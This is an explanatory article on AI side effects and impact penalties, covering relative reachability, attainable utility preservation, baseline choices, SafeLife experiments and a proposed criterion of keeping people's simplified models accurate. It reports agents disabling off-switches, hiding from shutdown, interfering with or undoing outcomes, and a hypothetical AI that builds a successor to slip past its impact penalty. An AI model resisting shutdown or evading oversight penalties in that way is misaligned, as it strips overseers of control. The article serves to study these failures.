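# Judging an AI's Side Effects by Whether People's Simplified Models of the World Stay Accurate

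## Side effects, baselines and the proposal to protect human models

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes in the world and that its stated objective neither asks for nor forbids. An impact measure is a number for how much an AI changes the world, which designers subtract from the AI's reward to discourage such changes. Researchers have proposed several impact measures and disagree mostly about which changes to penalize. One possible answer is that side effects are serious to the extent that they make people's simplified models of the world inaccurate. People plan with these models, which track a few broad variables, such as prices or departure times, and connect them with simple rules.

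### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in the way. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over if that saves even a moment. This would not be a malfunction, because an objective that covers only a small part of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest.

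The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase. But a room holds many things that a robot could ruin, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise them all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept going, smearing the mess through the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Designers who assume that customers sleep in beds are unlikely to anticipate this second problem, which emerged only once the machines were in use in Asia.

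Software agents also cause side effects. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the example of a web agent that is asked to book a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked for such behaviour in tests of language-model agents. Training against it can also work when the designer can name the harm. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty on specific, checkable actions cut destructive actions to a sixth of their level under training on outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands than before. A penalty had a more mixed result in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), where agents did favours for one another that could damage an absent team's work. Penalising harmful favours lowered the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the share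 of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

Both penalties require someone to specify the harm in advance. Impact measures are meant for harms that nobody thought to specify, so they penalize change in general. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why this might work. They split the reward a designer would ideally write into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write because the designer is already thinking about the task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, including everything that should stay as it is. However, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to hurt than to help, and a penalty on large changes roughly approximates the environment part. The approximation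 is rough because some changes are harmless or welcome, and these cannot be identified by size alone.

### States, actions and policies

Most of this research describes the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

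Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 that arrives after t steps is worth γ to the power t. With γ at 0.9, the same reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35. The best policy has the highest expected total reward after discounting.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, also assume a "noop" action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This gives "doing nothing" the definite meaning that the penalty needs.

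### A price on impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general form of the penalty in one line:

U = u − μR

Here U is what the AI maximises, and u measures how well it achieves its active goal, such as filtering spam or curing cancer. R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much that penalty counts relative to the goal. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u but not on R, because otherwise the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain on its task.

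The formula penalizes impact rather than banning it, as a safety rule would. Krakovna and colleagues show the advantage by comparing the vase with an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but a robot can walk around a vase and can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the path through the vase earns 10 points, the detour earns 9, an omelette earns 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as one unit of impact. With μ at 3, the path through the vase is worth 7, so the robot takes the detour. The omelette is still worth 47, so the robot breaks the eggs.

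Anyone who wants to use the formula has to settle what to compare, with which baseline, and at what weight.

The weight μ is hard to set. In the same example, the AI breaks the vase when μ is 0.5 and makes no omelette when μ is 60. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they think this is unsafe. The AI might stay idle through a million small reductions, and the next one might take μ straight past the useful range into the dangerous one. It's also possible that no useful range exists. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

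A baseline is the course of events with which the AI's effects are compared. Designers need one because the world changes even without the AI. If they penalised every difference from the starting state, the AI would have a reason to stop other people from changing things too. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI is never switched on, while Krakovna and colleagues use versions of the agent doing nothing, and each choice has its own faults. A baseline in this sense is used to measure change and, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, is not a standard for judging how well the AI performs.

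### What to compare

The last and hardest choice is how to measure an action's effects. Every action has physical effects on everything, because it moves some atoms, which move others, and the differences grow with time. Counting displaced atoms would therefore make every action's effects look enormous.

The first remedy that Armstrong and Levinstein offer is to describe the world coarsely. They pick a huge number of broad and unrelated variables, among them the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if all the variables agree. If V stands for one full list of values, the penalty is the largest difference, over all such lists, between the probability of V with the AI on and its probability with the AI off:

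R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the variables.

The formula uses probabilities because small acts sometimes have large results that nobody could have foreseen. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently and tips a very close election. Many other small events could have done the same, so the breakfast barely changes the odds as they stood beforehand and should count as low impact.

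Even a coarse description of the world can miss what matters to people. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, retell an argument about an AI that finds its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the orbits of the planets will deviate significantly within a billion years. Planetary orbits are very broad variables, but measured by the mass displaced, the death of every human being would be trivial compared with the shift in the orbits. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to include some account of what matters to people. Turner (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, rejects comparing world states and thinks the field's frequent use of vases as examples is a symptom of that mistake. Losing one's keys doesn't turn any object into a different one, but it still matters to the person locked out. For Turner, an event has impact on people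 when it changes how well they can achieve what they want.

The proposal to protect human models measures harm by whether the models people already plan with still work. It takes its variables from those models, and it too avoids using the raw difference between states.

### Values, rules and beliefs

A coarse-grained model tracks a few broad variables and treats many detailed states as the same. A bus timetable, for example, lists departures and arrivals but leaves out the driver, the engine and the traffic lights. Mornings that differ in those details can all count as "the 8:10 ran on time", which is all a passenger who has to be at work by nine needs to know.

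Now suppose the bus company hands its operations to an AI. The AI could alter three things, which are easy to confuse with one another.

It could change the value of a broad variable, for example by moving the 8:10 bus to 8:25. The company would then print a new timetable. Some passengers would be annoyed, but buses would still leave and arrive at the printed times.

The AI could break the rule that links the variables, for example by sending out buses minute by minute in response to demand. Even if there were as many buses per hour as before and the average journey were shorter, people could no longer use the printed times to decide when to leave the house.

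Or it could change what a passenger believes. The buses run exactly as they used to, and a faulty app shows the wrong times.

Beliefs can also become false without changing. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) give the example of a person who eats the cake in the fridge while somebody else still expects to have it after dinner. They count only true beliefs as knowledge, so a person can lose knowledge without any change in their beliefs. Passengers who have not heard about the new dispatching have lost knowledge in this way. If the company tells them, their beliefs become true again, but the old timetable does not become any more useful to them.

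### The predictability criterion

The predictability criterion penalizes an action as high impact if it makes people's working rules, the simplified models they plan with, predict less accurately than they would have under the baseline. As long as the rules still hold, the AI receives little penalty for changing a broad variable and none for changing details that no one's model includes. The bus company's AI could move the 8:10 bus to 8:25 with almost no penalty, but it would be penalized for making the printed times meaningless.

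The idea is attractive because people can usually cope with a new value if their rules still hold. They notice that the bus leaves later and set the alarm accordingly. When the rules fail, their attempts to adjust go wrong as well. But the criterion hardly counts the accident in the original vase example, because a household's rules about vases and wet carpets work as well afterward as before. People would therefore want other protections too.

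The proposal to protect human models is not an established method, and no published paper appears to state it in full. "Predictability criterion" is just a convenient name for it. Its parts come from several literatures. The penalty, the baseline and the idea of describing the world by broad variables come from work on impact measures.

The idea of a simple model's accuracy comes from research on causal abstraction, which connects complicated low-level causal models with simple high-level ones (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*). The version in Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) tests models on interventions, which set a variable from outside instead of observing it. This suits planning, since a plan is a decision to set something. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains the test as a comparison of two routes.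 One can intervene in the detailed system and then describe the result coarsely, or describe the intervention coarsely and use the simple model to predict the result. If the simple model is accurate, the two results agree. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) turns the disagreement into an error score. These methods judge models, and using them to penalise an AI is a further step.

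In related research on beliefs, Klassen and colleagues define an epistemic side effect as a side effect on what people or other agents know or believe. They also mention an earlier reward, not designed for safety, that encourages an agent to keep a human's belief stable, and they warn that this may be undesirable when the world is changing. If the buses change, a passenger's beliefs about them need to change too.

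*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) proposes penalising an agent when the outcome it expects is too uncertain. This sounds similar to the predictability criterion, but it concerns the agent's predictions rather than people's ability to predict their world. Holtman notes that such an agent has an incentive to press the people around it to become more predictable.

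Wentworth and Lorell's essay *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025) comes closest to stating the criterion. They picture a chef baking a cake in a restaurant kitchen with several other chefs. After using some of the eggs, the chef should put the rest where the others would expect to find them, or tell the others where they are now. Wentworth and Lorell want an AI to treat everyone else's plans this way, and they contrast such an AI with naive low-impact agents, which make no active effort to be predictable to others. They do not say how to measure the damage when something is not where others expect it to be.

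## Penalties on lost reachability and lost attainable utility

Two established impact measures count lost options. A robot that breaks a vase also rules out every later situation in which the vase is whole, such as one where someone puts flowers in it for dinner. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve goals that may be unrelated to its task. Researchers at DeepMind, Oregon State University and Berkeley developed these ideas between 2018 and 2020, mostly in small simulated worlds. They also found that a badly designed penalty can make an agent behave worse than it would with none.

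### Relative reachability

An older safeguard against irreversible actions rewards an agent for staying able to return to the state it started in. Krakovna and colleagues make "able to return" precise by defining the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies, so R describes the best route available. The factor γ discounts distant states as it discounts late rewards. Reachability ranges from 0 for a state the agent can never get to, to 1 for the state it is already in. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

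The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where R(s; s′) measures how reachable the baseline state s′ is from the current state s. The baseline state is the state the world would be in under the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent makes s′ impossible to reach, so once the agent has broken one vase, breaking more adds no penalty.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead:

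d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The formula averages, over all |S| states, how much harder each state x has become to reach than under the baseline. Negative values count as zero, so a gain for one state can't offset a loss for another. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that destroys one object and replaces it with another may keep the same amount of control, so a penalty on lost empowerment could miss the destruction.

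They work through an example of a room with two vases, which has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Under the baseline nobody touches the vases, and with γ at 1 all four states have reachability 1. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both vases whole or the one with only the second broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. The penalty for breaking both vases is 3/4, while the simpler penalty is 1 in both cases. With γ at 0.9 the penalties fall to 0.475 and 0.7, because some of the lost states were one step away under the baseline and so had a reachability of only 0.9.

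The first test was a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either path, because it ends up on the other side of the box, so the simple penalty is 1 for both. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the path that pushes the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

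Each agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one point per move. On a scale where 0 means the agent cornered the box and 1 means it took the longer path, agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. Agents with the simple penalty or no penalty scored 0.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights in each test and chose the one that did best on the designer's true preferences, which were hidden from the agent. The results show that a good weight exists in each of these worlds, but they don't show whether a designer could find it without measuring performance on those preferences. The exact method also needs the reachability of every state from every other, which means a million values for a world of 1,000 states. It treats all states as equally worth keeping, though Krakovna and colleagues suggest it could value some states more than others, perhaps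 by learning from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Reaching a particular state is only one kind of goal. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions, each representing a goal the agent might have had.

Turner and colleagues want to allow for designers making mistakes and then correcting them. If a factory robot has the wrong reward function, its designers can write a better one, but this comes too late if the robot has already wrecked expensive equipment. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected reward, even though nobody has written it yet. Turner and colleagues bet that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others. Going hiking makes it slower to get to the airport, and a broken machine makes it harder to make almost any product.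 If they are right, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals would probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

The penalty uses a standard quantity, Q(s, a). This is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and afterwards acts as well as possible for the goal in question. Each auxiliary goal i has its own Q, and the penalty adds up how far an action shifts them, compared with doing nothing:

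Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

The agent then maximizes its task reward minus a scaled version of this sum:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

λ is the penalty's weight, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, no-op), the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now. Without this scaling, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten would multiply the penalty by ten, even though the goals would be the same.

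In an invented example, suppose the agent could get 8 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on the other after doing nothing, but 2 and 7 after some action. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, which is divided by a scale of 14 and multiplied by λ. If λ is 0.67, the agent loses about 0.34 in task reward by taking the action.

Scaling also makes λ = 1 a natural reference point. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't achieve anything else after that, so every Q_i drops to zero and the penalty equals the scale. Dividing the penalty by the scale and multiplying by λ gives λ, so finishing is worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could lower λ until the agent does something useful, the procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein considered unsafe.

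In the invented example, the penalty counts the goal the agent became better at as well as the one it became worse at. Penalizing gains helps the designers keep their ability to correct a robot, even though nobody minds if it becomes more able to do what they really want. Suppose the robot expects them to switch it off. It would achieve nothing while off, so hiding somewhere in the factory raises all its Q_i above what they would be if it did nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. Because the formula uses the absolute value, it treats hiding as a very large change and penalizes it heavily. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hold an agent back from changes that people want.

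Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility, or nearly one. The two penalties are equal if each state has one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and only losses count.

### Three baselines, and what goes wrong with each

Both measures compare the agent's options now with its options under a baseline, and the choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of measure.

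If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Researchers call this interference. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish moves one square along the belt each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats it at the end. The agent has an unrelated goal square to reach, and can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1, so it mostly left the sushi alone. With the starting state as baseline, agents penalized using either measure scored 0. They knocked the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it, because eating it would rule out every future that includes the dish.

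The inaction baseline removes this problem by comparing the world with one in which the agent has done nothing since the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

However, the inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. Once the agent saves it, states with a broken vase are a few steps away, and discounted reachability counts those extra steps as a loss. The agent receives this small penalty at every step while the vase stays whole. Agents with discounted relative reachability therefore collected the 50 points, put the vase back on the belt, and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored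 0.98. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided the problem when it penalized only losses, because the agent could still put the vase back, so saving it made no states unreachable.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to deal with offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, given everything the agent has done so far. The agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, at the same step it gets the reward. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase.

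But a stepwise comparison can miss effects that take time. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands the fall is part of the baseline. In a numerical example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the second. The actual effect on the agent's future is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their γ of 0.996.

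The remedy is to simulate both branches forward with the agent idle and compare the later states. The dropped vase breaks in only one branch, so the difference shows up. These simulations are called inaction rollouts.

These penalties assume that doing nothing is harmless and well defined. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline for a car, but a designer would need a different baseline for each kind of task. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that one of the obstacles to using these measures in the real world is the difficulty of defining "doing nothing" there.

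Turner and colleagues compared the design choices on five gridworlds. The agent could get a crate stuck in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, save a vase and then return it to the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. Completing the task earned 1 point, and the side effect carried a 2-point penalty that the agent never observed. The attainable utility agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions.

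| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
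| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, only losses | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed on the off-switch and the vase, but so did the attainable utility agents with the corresponding design choices, so these results don't show that attainable utility is the better measure. Turner and colleagues themselves expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, under the inaction baseline, agents with either measure disabled the off-switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted gains too.

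The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from getting the crate stuck. Very few random reward functions should resemble "don't get the crate stuck", so if abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number of auxiliary goals for protection.

### Future tasks

Relative reachability and attainable utility were both built on formulas that seemed to capture impact. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) instead starts with why side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase would make no difference in a room that nobody would ever use again.

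In this version, the agent receives an extra reward for how well it could carry out a future task, averaged over many possible tasks. Each task is to reach some state, and all states are equally likely. A task that the agent could finish in N steps contributes γ^N.

On its own, this extra reward leads to interference, which Krakovna and colleagues were the first to define formally. Their definition considers an agent that receives only the extra reward, with no reward for the current task. If that agent can do better than by following the baseline policy, the extra reward gives it a reason to interfere.

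They show how easily this happens with a world of just two states, "food on the plate" and "food eaten". By default the first turns into the second and never back, but the agent can prevent this change. F(plate) and F(eaten) are the probabilities that a future task will call for each state. The agent has a reason to interfere whenever F(plate) is greater than (1 − γ) × F(eaten). With γ at 0.99, it will take the food away unless a future task is at least a hundred times as likely to call for eaten food as for food on the plate.

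To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy up to now and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit only once both have finished:

V = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. If the real agent needs three steps and the reference agent needs five, the credit is γ⁵, so the real agent gains nothing by being in a better position. If the reference agent can never finish because someone has eaten the food, the task is worth nothing to either agent, and the real agent has no reason to guard the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this method removes every interference incentive when the world contains no chance events. In such worlds it also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and so provides a derivation for that penalty.

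The proof fails when events are random. Suppose a person walks in and knocks over the vase one time in ten. The agent should stay out of the way in that one case and protect the vase in the other nine. To do that, it would have to know which case it is in, and it can't learn that from an average over all ten. A simulation can rerun the same random numbers with the agent idle, but nobody can do that in the real world.

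Krakovna and colleagues also came to reject the stepwise baseline, because of the following example. An agent has to go to the store and opens the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The agent receives a penalty for this risk when it opens the door, but it has to open the door anyway. After that, the stepwise baseline treats the open door and the broken vase as the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. Comparing the outcome with a world where the agent did nothing from the start does give it a reason, because the vase is still whole in that world.

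Closing the door is clearly a good kind of offsetting. Krakovna said on AXRP that this had changed her mind about the stepwise baseline, which prevents useful offsetting as well as harmful offsetting. She now preferred the plain inaction baseline and wanted the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. For example, an agent that is rewarded for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for picking it up, has no reason to put it back.

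The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that this could work for ambitious tasks. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do things they otherwise wouldn't have done. Those consequences are the point of the cure, but under the inaction baseline they all count as impact, and no designer could list them in the task reward. Krakovna agreed that this was an open problem. She mentioned resetting the baseline once the task is complete, but called it a bit hacky.

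The experiments with future tasks used the sushi and box worlds again, and a puzzle in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. Here Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task, which a real designer could also do. Without the reference agent, the agent took the sushi. With it, the agent caused no interference and no side effects in any world small enough for an exact calculation. In the coin puzzle, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state got every box stuck, because it had already lost that reward by collecting a coin.

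The exact method ran out of memory once the puzzle had three boxes. Estimating the future-task reward with a small neural network still worked, but less reliably. The agent using these estimates caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty.

### SafeLife

Most early research on side effects used worlds small enough to solve with a lookup table, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much harder environment, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells to earn points, and a single careless step can set off a chain reaction. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and attainable utility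 both needed more research before either could work in such large, changing worlds.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, while the gridworlds had dozens, so the agent had to learn its Q values with neural networks. The random reward functions used earlier would have taken far too long to learn. Instead, the agent first acted randomly for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress its observations into a single number. This number had no intended meaning and was used as the only auxiliary reward.

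The task reward ignored green cells, and the experimenters used them to measure side effects. They compared where the green cells were at the end of each episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty.

| Task | Points, compared with PPO | Side effects, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
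| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 27.8% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues also tested a much cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the start. It prevented more side effects than attainable utility did on the task of removing red cells and the one with many green cells, though it earned fewer points. Those worlds mostly stay as they are unless the agent disturbs them, so counting changed cells comes close to measuring side effects directly. When new cells appeared at random, the agent under the crude penalty wandered about and usually scored nothing. Attainable utility has the advantage that it penalizes reversible changes only lightly, so the agent can push a crate aside and put it back later.

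The main results come from the levels the agents had trained on, but some versions of the penalty also showed promise in a separate experiment with a new level for every episode. In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, whereas in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked worse. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain this, though the networks may have learned the additional goals badly. Without an explanation, it is hard to say how much of the success was due to abilities going together, as the theory holds. With the penalty's weight at 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

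These experiments all involved small agents that learned one game from scratch, and they are several years old. More recent work has focused more on changing the method than on repeating the tests. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which adjusts the weight during operation, also lets designers replace the Q values with any scoring function, so the approach can be used where nobody can compute what an agent could attain. But its guarantees depend on someone being able to recognize an undesirable outcome, so they don't cover harms that nobody has thought of.

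Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies a network that learns to bring people water when they are thirsty, but one of the results concerns penalties in general. A fixed penalty can keep an agent from harmful actions if the rewards it could earn are bounded and the penalty is large enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had built such a bound into their formula. Without one, Balogh relies on a veto instead. Unbounded rewards are also a concern for attainable utility preservation. In the gridworlds, the agent received a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.67 for finishing the task. If the reward had been 1,000, a penalty of that size would hardly have mattered.

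### Armstrong's objection

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains because an agent that becomes better at almost everything is gaining power. Stuart Armstrong, the co-author of the earlier low-impact proposal, objects that this works only in typical situations. An ordinary robot that gains power becomes better at most of its auxiliary goals, but a sufficiently capable agent could look for unusual situations in which it gains power without changing the measured quantities. Armstrong calls this model splintering, where an old concept, here "power", no longer clearly applies in new conditions.

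His main example is an AI that builds a second, far more capable AI with the same task. The first AI programs the second to limit what the first can do, so that the first could achieve each auxiliary goal about as well as if it had done nothing. The penalty depends only on what the first AI could achieve, so it stays close to zero while the second AI pursues the task without a penalty.

Turner replied by proposing that the penalty use the agent's own task as its only auxiliary goal, because an agent seeks power to do better at that task. Keeping its measured ability at some random goal constant would not help the agent, since it would still be penalized for becoming much better able to do its task.

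Armstrong found a way around this as well. The first AI programs the second so that, if it is finished on schedule, it spends one turn restraining the first and then starts on the task. If it is finished a turn late, it starts on the task immediately. Work on the task begins at the same moment either way. At every stage, another turn of building is therefore worth exactly as much as a turn of doing nothing, so the penalty is zero. Turner largely accepted the argument. He replied that earlier problems people had thought fatal to the method had turned out to be fixable, and wondered whether some design would remove the agent's incentive to restrict itself. That seems a fair reason to keep looking, but it doesn't answer the objection.

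This problem affects relative reachability somewhat less. A second AI lets the first gain more power than the penalty is supposed to allow, but it doesn't let the first lose more. Relative reachability is meant to ensure that the agent can still reach many states, and it still does so. In its usual form, it never limited gains in power.

### The agent's options and other people's

The trick with the second AI is possible because both measures describe what the agent itself could still do. R(s; x) describes whether the agent could get to x, and Q_i(s, a) describes how well it could pursue goal i. The same is true of future tasks, which the agent imagines carrying out itself. The agent's options stand in for people's options. This usually works for vases, because if the robot can't put flowers in a vase, nobody else can either.

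Like Naiff and Goel, Krakovna thinks a useful measure probably needs some information about what people care about. On AXRP, she mentioned another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the loss could be serious if there was something special about it. The penalty could account for this by weighting states differently. She was unsure whether learning the weights would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general, though a separate penalty might be easier for people to inspect.

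Weights would not help when the agent keeps an option that other people lose. A robot that locks a storeroom and keeps the key can still reach every state it could reach before. Some researchers have therefore proposed penalties based on other agents' returns. Similarly, the bus company's AI could go back to the printed timetable any morning, so its own options have hardly changed, but a passenger with a copy of the timetable doesn't know when to leave the house.

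## How AI activity makes working models fail

A simplified model works only while the things it leaves out stay roughly as they were. A bus timetable leaves out how the company dispatches its buses, and passengers don't need to know this until the company changes it. Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, call everything a model leaves out its context. In their simplest example, people expect a switch to control a light, and it does until the power goes out.

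Someone could add the power supply to the model, but it would still leave out the bulb and the wiring. No model can include everything, so a change in context can break any rule. A capable AI can cause such a change by creating conditions in which nobody has tested the rule, by using the rule in a way that people respond to, or by raising a measured quantity until it no longer tracks what people wanted to measure.

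### Untested conditions

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, where R is a constant. For one mole of nitrogen or carbon dioxide in a 25-litre container at room temperature, it is accurate to within half a percent. If someone compresses the gas to half a litre at the same temperature, the law predicts a pressure of about 50 bar. The van der Waals equation also accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. It gives about 49 bar for nitrogen and 40 bar for carbon dioxide, so one now has to know which gas is in the container to predict the pressure.

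Armstrong uses the gas laws to explain model splintering, the idea behind his objection to attainable utility preservation. He describes a model as a set of features, a set of environments where the model is valid, and predictions of some features from others. A finer model adds features that separate situations the old one treated as the same. An old concept splinters when its reasonable translations into the finer model disagree. Extra detail alone does not cause splintering. The van der Waals equation distinguishes between gases even at ordinary pressure, but its predictions for them are so similar there that the ideal gas law remains usable.

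One reader objected that Armstrong was combining two different events. In the first, the world moves outside the conditions a model was built for. For example, a classifier that has only ever seen black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat, even though its model hasn't changed. In the second, a learner refines its model while the world stays the same. The first event matters more for side effects, because an AI can cause it simply by acting.

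New technology has already done this to a rule that people depended on. Canadian fishery scientists estimated the amount of cod in the sea from what fishermen caught:

catch per unit of effort = q × amount of fish

Scientists modeling the cod population assumed that q, the "catchability coefficient", was constant. According to Kummerfeld and Danks, their estimates were accurate from 1962 to 1974. Then fishermen adopted new technology and got to know the area better, while the shrinking cod population gathered in dense pockets. A good catch no longer meant plenty of fish. The scientists kept using the old model to set catch limits in the 1980s, and the fishery collapsed in 1992. The cod population fell to less than 1% of its original size.

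AI coding tools have had a similar effect on measures of programmers' work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were privately using AI. They followed the work from lines of code to finished releases.

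| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

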